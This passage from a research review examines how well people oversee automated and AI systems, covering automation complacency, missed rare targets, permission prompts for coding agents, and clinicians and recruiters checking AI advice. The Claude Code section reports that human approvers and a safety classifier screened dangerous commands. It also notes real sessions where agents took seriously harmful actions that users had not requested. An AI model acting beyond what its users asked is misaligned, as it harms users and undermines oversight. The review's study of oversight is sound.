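| Performance on the main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. They found no degree of automation below which routine performance improved without this loss, which is evidence against the advice to automate a moderate amount.

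The other two results are less secure. Six of the 12 experiments on workload found that it fell with more automation, four found no difference and two found that it rose. The average narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) was one of the exceptions, with people reporting more workload under higher automation but also having better situation awareness. Four of the 11 experiments on awareness found no effect.

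The losses were greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared systems that analysed information with systems that chose actions. The average τ across these experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware enough to take over. They recommend leaving people some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

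This finding bears most directly on error patching, because people who receive finished work, unlike those who receive only an analysis, also get the machine's decisions about what to do. But the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey and Onnasch's own group.

Such results may also not apply to real work. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. These showed no clear difference, but so few experiments could easily miss one. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber's complaint that such experiments give inconsistent results, argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They doubt that anyone can predict performance in a control room from general rules about levels of automation. Wickens (2017),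 a co-author of the 2014 analysis, defends the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

Studies of partly automated cars have mixed results too. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that others found otherwise and that earlier findings on workload also conflict.

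### The low-prevalence effect

Visual search experiments have tested more directly how rarity affects detection, and found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when one display in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

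Reviewing a machine's output is more like screening images for rare targets than like a classic vigilance task. The signal in a vigilance experiment appears only briefly, but in screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays until the expert chooses to move on. People miss rare targets in screening even though they can look for as long as they want.

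The effect also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

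Besides the difference in prevalence, the readers in the session knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. It is less clear whether the radiologists were merely more reluctant to report a cancer in the clinic. They flagged 20% of the healthy cases there and 27% in the session, a difference that was not statistically significant. If these rates are taken at face value, d′ (the ability to tell cancers from healthy cases) was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session. Greater reluctance alone would have produced a miss rate of about 17% in the clinic. The remaining misses may reflect lapses of attention or the crudeness of treating 14 radiologists as one reader.

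Across many experiments, people missed rare targets mostly because they became more cautious about reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the most extreme results came from small studies, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

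The shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find, which probably leads people to expect nothing to be there. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate how large the shift is in jobs where people seldom learn what they missed.

Some of the misses may have simpler causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people searching for rare targets got into the habit of quickly answering "absent", and often noticed their mistake as they made it. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these errors. This explanation suits a fast task with two keys but is less convincing for a radiologist writing up a mammogram. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,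 Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

Boredom may explain more missed rare targets than the standard account allows. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the groups. However, the researchers relied on self-reports of mind wandering and did not manipulate it, so the causal claim is weaker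 than the title suggests. If the claim holds, making the work less monotonous would help reviewers catch rare errors more than reminding them of the stakes would.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs assessed search performance across millions of trials of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So a person can be good at finding faults in general and still miss most of the unusual ones.

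### The dispute over complacency

Becoming reluctant to report rare things is often sensible. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a related objection to the complacency experiments. A person with several jobs must divide their time, and even the best division leaves some failures unseen, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the person checked too little. To prove that, an experimenter has to compare how often the person looked with how often they should have. Moray and Inagaki argued that the experiments had mostly inferred complacency from the misses alone.

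The objection applies to the 1993 flight simulation. People whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures while doing the same other tasks, so catching more was evidently possible. But they may have steered or managed fuel worse as a result, and we can't tell which group divided its attention better without knowing how much each task mattered. Even the ideal reviewer in Lijo's model misses most faults once they are rare, so a low catch rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

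Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried to meet the objection in their 2008 experiment. They identified the readings a person would need to verify the aid's diagnosis of a fault, and recorded which ones the person looked up. This measures checking directly, without relying on misses. But complete verification is a demanding standard, and someone with other duties might be right not to meet it.

The dispute does not affect the detection claim, which is about the fraction of errors people catch and not whether they are to blame. It does make "complacency" a risky name for the result. A manager who thinks reviewers are careless will tell them to try harder, which will not help reviewers who already divide their time well.

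### What carries over to generative systems

The conditions that produced complacency in 1993 are common in work with generative systems. People have other tasks, the system behaves consistently, and its failures come without warning. It is also easy to distinguish analysis from action in these systems. Summarising documents counts as analysis, while drafting a plan and carrying it out counts as action unless the person takes a real part in the plan.

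The numerical results of these experiments apply less well to generative systems than the experimental conditions do. Every case in the experiments had a right answer that the researchers knew, such as a biopsy result. A generated report can be misleading in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a paragraph contains an error, which leaves no agreed total of errors for calculating a hit rate. Open-ended output could well be harder to check, since people miss the rarest items even when they search for a fixed set.

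People's standard for what counts as an error may also change. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. This widening has not reliably appeared in visual search. If it happened with generative systems, a reviewer might start correcting awkward phrases once most of the factual errors were gone. The number of corrections would then stay the same while the output improved, and a log of corrections would overstate how much was still wrong.

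Time pressure is also usually lower with generative systems. A reviewer can take time over a draft, and a programmer can run tests or ask for an explanation. Few people have to take over by hand within seconds, as a pilot does when an autopilot fails, so slow recovery matters mainly for agents that act on live systems. Passive processing is probably the more serious risk in ordinary use, because extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to understand the work.

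Users of generative systems have generally chosen the task, or at least know why they want it done. They may therefore care more than a paid participant hunting for the letter T, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation does reduce misses. But the radiologists had good reason to care, since they believed the patients were real, and they still missed 30% of the cancers. Users who chose the task also know what it is meant to achieve. Participants in these experiments did not need to know that, because the experimenters had decided in advance what the system was for, and so nobody in the flight simulation could have concluded that the plane was going to the wrong place.

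## Experiments on people checking AI output

Someone who approves a coding agent's commands is also looking for a rare target, because nearly all of the commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people do this. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

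Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

### Fatigue or expectation

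The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect approval fatigue, the low-prevalence effect, or both, since 50 harmless prompts in a row would teach even a well-rested person that danger is unlikely. A break after the fiftieth prompt would help to separate the two, because rest should relieve fatigue without making danger seem more likely. Anthropic doesn't report such a test, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

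Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate d′, a measure of how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused about 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse permission prompts in real work, their overall d′ was about 0.8, compared with about 1.4 for the radiologists who read mammograms in the clinic. The classifier's 89% is also reported without the rate at which it blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

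The testers rarely caught dangerous commands that the classifier missed, although people who favour keeping a person in the loop often hope for this. Testers refused six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with about 15% of those it stopped. Combining the two would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. The testers seem to have mostly recognised dangers that the classifier also detected. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might do better, though, because they would have far less to read and more reason to expect trouble.

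Some features of the study probably made human review look worse than it is. The testers had none of their own work to lose, and in a disposable test environment it can be reasonable to approve a command that would be reckless elsewhere. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, so many may have concentrated on the coding. The study also covered only visibly harmful commands, which the classifier was built to stop. A command that was safe but served the wrong goal would have passed both the testers and the classifier. Anthropic published the figures while announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts by default, so it had a stake in the result.

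The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, where the users' own work was at stake. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users picked their own settings and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

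### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* compared better and worse AI for recommending which job applicants to interview. Anthropic's experiment didn't vary the quality of its agents, so it can't show what happens as a system improves.

He started from a simple model. A recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or make an effort to find out the right answer for certain. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts 0.2. The recruiter will then check an applicant only if, given the AI's recommendation, the chance that the applicant is good is between 20% and 80%. A more precise AI leaves fewer applicants in that range, so the recruiter checks fewer. The recruiter decides perfectly with a useless AI, because they check everyone, and with a flawless AI, because there is nothing to check. Between those extremes the decisions are worse,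 and over some range of AI quality, a better AI leads to worse decisions.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge 44 applicants on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a practically perfect one, or none. Those given an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters practised on the first 12 applicants with feedback and could earn a bonus of up to $20, depending on their accuracy. The main results come from the other 32 applicants and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

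Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly put in more effort, spending about 30 seconds on each applicant, compared with about 19 for those with the better AI and 20 for those without AI. It was much less clear whether they made better decisions. Recruiters made the right call 72% of the time without AI, 74% with the better AI and 75% with the weaker one, and the difference between the two AI groups was well within chance. On a ten-point measure that Dell'Acqua also used, which took account of recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI were ahead by about 0.2 points. That difference was at about the usual threshold for statistical significance (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

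His averages allow a more direct test of the detection claim. Each decision either followed the AI or overrode it, and was either right or wrong, so the last two rows of this table can be calculated from the first three.

| Per 100 applicants (approximate) | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations by the AI | 25 | 15 |
| Recommendations the recruiters followed | 53 | 74 |
| Right decisions by the recruiters | 75 | 74 |
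| Wrong recommendations they overrode | 24 | 8 |
| Right recommendations they overrode | 23 | 18 |

Recruiters overrode nearly all of the weaker AI's mistakes but only about half of the better AI's. The better AI made fewer mistakes, but more of them got through, about seven per 100 applicants instead of one. These figures are rough, because a change of a point or two in the averages would shift them noticeably. Recruiters with the weaker AI overrode it almost half the time, including on 23 applicants where it was right, so they probably corrected many of its mistakes by ignoring it rather than by spotting the errors.

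Harder errors, as well as inattention, could explain the lower catch rate. An AI that gets the easy applicants right makes its mistakes on the hard ones, which are probably hard for people too. If so, people would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as a system improved, even if they tried as hard as before and lost no skill. Dell'Acqua's experiment can't separate this from reduced effort, because the better AI differed both in how often it was wrong and in which applicants it was wrong about.

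Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues from the same numbers that recruiters using the better AI would have done better to leave its recommendations alone, since the AI was right 85% of the time by itself and the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. The objection is fair for a task with one known answer. The model assumes that effort always produces the right decision, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked without AI. Collins also doubts that the difference in decisions would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The instructions described one AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", among other small changes, and he thinks the wording may have mattered more than the percentages.

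The experiment provides evidence about the effect of AI capability but very little about the effect of rare errors, since even the better AI was wrong about one applicant in seven. Recruiters showed little sign of fatigue, working faster in the second half of the task with about the same accuracy, but the whole task was meant to take only an hour. The client had already decided that only mathematics counted, so the recruiters had no goals to set. The result can therefore support the claim about detection but has no bearing on the claim about composition.

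### Physicians with an AI that got worse

People may also have to notice when a system they rely on gets worse. In a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, then to 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

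A physician who always agreed with the AI would have scored 90% at the start and 0% at the end. The physicians therefore overrode too many correct answers at first. By the end, the AI was always wrong and the physicians were right more than half the time, so they must have rejected most of its answers. Yet most of them didn't report a decline. They apparently disagreed with one answer after another without concluding that the system had broken down.

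This is a little surprising after the 1993 flight simulations, in which changes in reliability kept people alert. The difference may be that failures were easier to recognize in the simulations, where the computer missed malfunctions that participants could see on the gauges. A misread heart sound can pass for an ordinary difference of opinion between two listeners, and people don't keep count of those.

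Two features of the design make the drop in accuracy harder to interpret. The AI only got worse over time, so its least reliable stage came last, when the physicians had been working longest. In that stage the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which might have confused physicians even without AI. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that the failure was more abrupt than most in practice. He notes that the researchers call their findings initial evidence.

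Errors became more common during the heart-sound study, so it can't show how people handle errors that become rarer as systems improve. It does cast doubt on the idea that people will check less carefully while a system works well but more carefully if it gets worse.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's errors may be more persuasive than those of a heart-sound classifier, because the language model gives reasons as well as an answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. According to the review, the best estimates of automation bias come from experiments with simpler systems. There is now good evidence, however, that physicians sometimes follow wrong advice from a language model.

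In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw its actual recommendations, and half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, independent graders gave the first group an average score of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

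These averages mix the altered cases with the unaltered ones. If the second group did as well as the first on its three unaltered cases, its top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the altered ones. So physicians often got the right answer despite the advice. Some may not have seen it, since about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the second group's lower score came from being misled and how much from missing the good advice that presumably helped the first group. A physician who ignored every recommendation would also have scored lower than one who followed good ones. The trial shows that the quality of the advice affects the result even among people trained to question it, but automation bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

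An earlier experiment found a far larger effect in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

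The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble what often happens when people try a new model. They test it on a few examples, find that it works, and rely on it from then on. But ten correct answers are weak evidence, because a system that is wrong on 10% of cases would still get ten in a row right about a third of the time.

None of this research on wrong advice made the errors rare. The AI was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial and in nearly a third of the later mammograms. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers before rarity or fatigue can do much to worsen their performance. Across the wider medical literature, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that clinicians made substantially worse decisions when the AI was wrong. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less as a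 group, but individuals often couldn't tell which recommendations to trust. Explanations sometimes helped and sometimes made people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

### Frequent errors and hidden patterns

People also miss many errors when errors are common and looking for them is explicitly part of the job. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that judges videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in about a quarter of the system's judgements, and experts said how far they agreed with each judgement. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgements, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points on the rating scale, but only 29% of those off by two.

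The tasks behind this 44% and the 13.6% in Anthropic's study are too different for the gap to show the effect of rarity. One group knew it was checking an AI's opinions, while the other was trying to get some coding done. Isolating that effect would require giving similar people the same errors at different rates, as Evans and colleagues did with real mammograms in a clinic. None of the experiments described here does this with a generative system, so the case that rarity will make people worse at checking such systems still rests mainly on the older research on visual search.

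Reviewers in *EduPanel* caught large errors more often than small ones. If better models mostly stop making large errors but still make some small ones, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Small errors can still do great harm; a tiny mistake in a program can delete a database.

Some errors don't show up in any single output. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat imaginary patients with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how patients responded. In the first experiment, 70% of the patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians chose whether to treat each of 60 patients and learned straight away whether the patient had recovered, so they had enough information to discover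 that the labels were wrong.

Most of the physicians didn't discover this. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. Their own choices had produced evidence in favor of the labels, because at those treatment rates about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others. The physicians also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug.

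Physicians who thought well of AI were no more affected than the rest. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't notice that either. The task was artificial, and the physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, so it was sensible to believe it at first, but they then failed to learn from the outcomes. The experiment bears on whether correction is enough, though not on capability, rarity or fatigue. No individual outcome was an error that a physician could have repaired. The physicians would have had to compare the groups to see the problem, like the research leader in Baum and colleagues' thought experiment, whose agent kept declining meetings with students.

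### Forming a view first

If seeing the AI's answer draws people toward it, one possible remedy is to have them commit to their own answer first, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. The heart-sound study tested this by having some of the physicians form a view before they saw the AI's classification. Neely reports that it did not improve their performance. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's classification first.

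That last result is weak evidence by itself. With only 48 physicians split between the groups, much of the 13-point gap could easily be due to chance, and Neely gives no margin of error. It's also unclear why the method failed. Forming a view first protects people from a wrong AI only if that view is right and they stick to it. The physicians may have abandoned good answers when the AI disagreed, or they may have formed poor ones, which would be understandable when the sound and the picture didn't match.

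Another randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, found no advantage in having clinicians assess a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Clinicians scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 82% when they made their own assessment first. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In 36% of their cases, the clinicians who went first improved their decisions about the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI.

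The two trials tested the method under very different conditions. Holding firmly to an independent view would have hurt people in *From Tool to Teammate*, where the AI generally helped, but would have benefited them in the final stage of the heart-sound study. Forming a view first made no reliable difference in one trial and did not help in the other, which is disappointing for a remedy meant to make people less dependent on AI.

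*EduPanel* shows that independence from the AI can fail to help. Its experts mostly kept to their own ratings, and they were no more likely to revise them when the AI was right (17% of instances) than when its output contained a planted error (21%). Cognitive forcing mainly exercises the skill of keeping one's own judgement, which is separate from knowing when to give it up.

These trials also study how people reach answers rather than how they set goals. A physician who forms a view before seeing the AI's output is still interpreting a sound or a set of symptoms, within a task that someone else has defined. The trials don't test whether developers would notice more problems in an agent's plan if they first wrote down what the feature should do.

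### Whether people lose the skill to check

The experiments so far measured how well participants used their existing skills in a session. Bainbridge also worried that such skills would fade or that newcomers would never acquire them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second possibility with software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library.

In one experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. All of them had used Python at least weekly for more than a year. Half could use an AI assistant that had access to their code and could write a correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers knew the quiz was coming, but were encouraged to work as quickly as they could.

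The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI 67%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on questions that asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. In its account of the study, Anthropic suggests that this happened because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. If so, people learn to recognise an assistant's mistakes partly by working through errors that a good assistant would spare them.

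How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
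| Left all of the coding to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started by asking questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The last group came closest to error patching. Its members asked the assistant to fix problems as they came up, and they had the lowest scores and the longest times. But there were only four of them, and they may have asked for so many repairs because they were already struggling. The researchers say this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect.

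The randomised comparison is sounder, though it quizzed people minutes after the task and did not test what they knew a month later. Participants also didn't have to catch an AI's errors. The quiz tested abilities that a reviewer would need, so people who score lower on it would plausibly miss more errors, but this is unproven. The study provides no direct evidence about rarity or fatigue. Its evidence about capability is indirect. A more capable assistant makes it easier to leave all of the coding to it, and the people who did so finished fastest and learned little.

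Colonoscopy provides evidence that experienced people lose a skill. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous, and some now work with an AI that points out suspicious areas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using such systems routinely in late 2021, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after that point.

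Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Exposure to AI remained associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for factors including the patient's age and sex.

The study was observational, as Zhou (2025) makes clear in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have contributed to the lower detection rate. Nobody knew how many patients had adenomas, so the detection rate doesn't measure what share of those patients were identified, and it could have fallen partly because fewer of the later patients had any. Adjusting for age and sex reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

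Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A few months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, but long enough to get used to a system that highlights suspicious areas and to look less carefully when it is switched off. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspects that overreliance is part of the explanation, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI for several weeks. If detection recovered within days, the doctors had probably changed their habits, but if it took months, they had probably lost some of their ability.

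The study concerns dependence built up over months, not fatigue within a single session as in Anthropic's tests. It also concerns the doctors' work without AI, and they may still have found more adenomas overall when the AI was on. By contrast, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

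## Directing or editing: studies of writing, image making and mathematics with AI

The recruiters and physicians in those experiments worked on tasks that somebody else had defined, so the results can't show what happens when people give up directing the work. Studies of creative work come closer to testing this, because a researcher can have one group decide what a poem is about and another repair a poem that a machine has already written.

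### Poems and stories

In the first of two experiments in *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration* (McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys, 2024), 48 people wrote an eight-line poem alone. Another 48 received a finished poem from an AI system, on a theme the system had picked at random, and could rewrite any line, swap it for one of the system's alternatives, or delete everything and start again. Ten published poets then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 40 without knowing where they came from. Poems by people working alone averaged 18.2, edited poems 12.6, and poems the system wrote unaided 9.5. The gap between writing alone and editing was large, at about 1.2 standard deviations.

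The rules let editors discard the draft, so they could have done as well as the people who wrote alone. Most editors evidently kept enough of it to lower their scores. McGuire and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the text in front of them and change too little.

The second experiment, with 152 people, added a group of co-creators, who chose a theme from a list, wrote the first line, and then alternated lines with the system. Their poems averaged 14.7, compared with 12.5 for editors and 15.7 for people writing alone. The researchers write that the deficit disappears with co-creation, because the difference between co-creators and people writing alone was not statistically significant. But with about 50 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from one point in the co-creators' favour to three points against them.

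McGuire and colleagues credit the improvement partly to creative self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do creative work well. Editors rated theirs at 3.7 out of 7 and co-creators at 4.6. A simpler explanation is that co-creators wrote half the lines themselves, and people in this study wrote better poetry than the machine did. The system was a small neural network trained on ordinary prose, far weaker than a current chatbot. When the machine's writing is worse than the person's, keeping more of it will lower the score. An editor who starts from a good draft might well beat someone writing alone, and the researchers note that they didn't test a more advanced system.

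Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, also used a model that is now old, ChatGPT 3.5, but their design does more to separate the direction of a piece from its wording. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with AI on a second day. For the second story, they divided the students at random into three groups:

- One group left everything to ChatGPT and only confirmed or rejected what it produced.
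- A second group thought up and outlined the story without AI, then let ChatGPT draft and edit it, again only confirming or rejecting the result.
- The third group worked with ChatGPT at every stage.

Four people rated each story from 1 to 7. Stories from students who only confirmed scored 0.34 points lower than those from students who wrote the outline, and 0.32 lower than those from students who collaborated throughout. The outliners had no more control over the draft than the confirmers did, so the difference came from who supplied the idea and the plan. Since outliners also did about as well as students who collaborated throughout, deciding what to write seems to have mattered more than staying involved in the drafting, at least for stories.

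A third of a point is a modest loss, and confirming is a narrower role than error patching, which at least lets a person repair a sentence. But the loss fell mainly on the better writers. Among students who only confirmed, the quality of the first day's story no longer predicted the quality of the second, because strong writers did worse than strong writers in the other groups, not because weak writers did better. Students finished about 36% faster with AI, and the time saved did not reliably differ between groups, so setting the direction added little time.

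The stories also became more alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning, stories written without AI averaged 0.65, compared with 0.71 for outliners, 0.74 for full collaborators and 0.78 for confirmers. A student reading one competent story cannot see that forty classmates have accepted a similar one, so checking it more carefully would not have helped.

### Goals that come from the assistant

Both experiments fixed people's roles in advance, but in ordinary use a person's role can be hard to identify, even for that person. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from an AI. Another student dictates every goal and constraint and uses the model only to write the text. The second student did more of the directing, even though the first student's essay looks more like their own work.

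To tell such cases apart, Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, a method for tracing each goal in a conversation to whoever introduced it. It treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements. "A full-day itinerary for Manhattan" is an outcome, and "include a rest stop after lunch" is a requirement, a condition that the result either meets or doesn't. The analysis, which language models carry out, has four steps:

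1. Split the conversation into single actions, and label each one as shaping a goal, executing it, or neither.
2. List the requirements, and record which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. Score how strongly each action influenced each requirement, with 1 to 3 for context that prompted it indirectly and 4 or 5 for actions that dealt with it explicitly.
4. Add up the scores for each speaker and role.

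Speaker p's contribution to requirement r in role ρ is M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), where I is the influence score and the sum covers p's actions a in that role. Suppose a user asks for an easy pace because their mother tires quickly, and the assistant proposes a rest stop after lunch. If the request scores 3 and the proposal 5, the assistant gets five-eighths of the credit for the rest stop, and the user keeps the credit for wanting an itinerary.

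Kim and colleagues applied this to 638 real conversations with chatbots from five companies, selected for sustained collaboration. Of these, 293 were about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. People did 75% to 89% of the goal shaping, depending on the task, and the models did nearly all of the execution. But the models' share of the goal shaping grew as the goals became more specific. The models rarely set the overall outcome but introduced 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

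In conversations about writing and planning, users kept supplying most of the new requirements, whereas in data analysis the assistants eventually supplied more. Many of the users' later requirements were reactions to something the assistant had made. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had introduced under the assistant's indirect influence. About 60% arose when the assistant delivered a draft or other material and the user then realised what else they wanted. A count of corrections would probably include many of these late additions to the goal.

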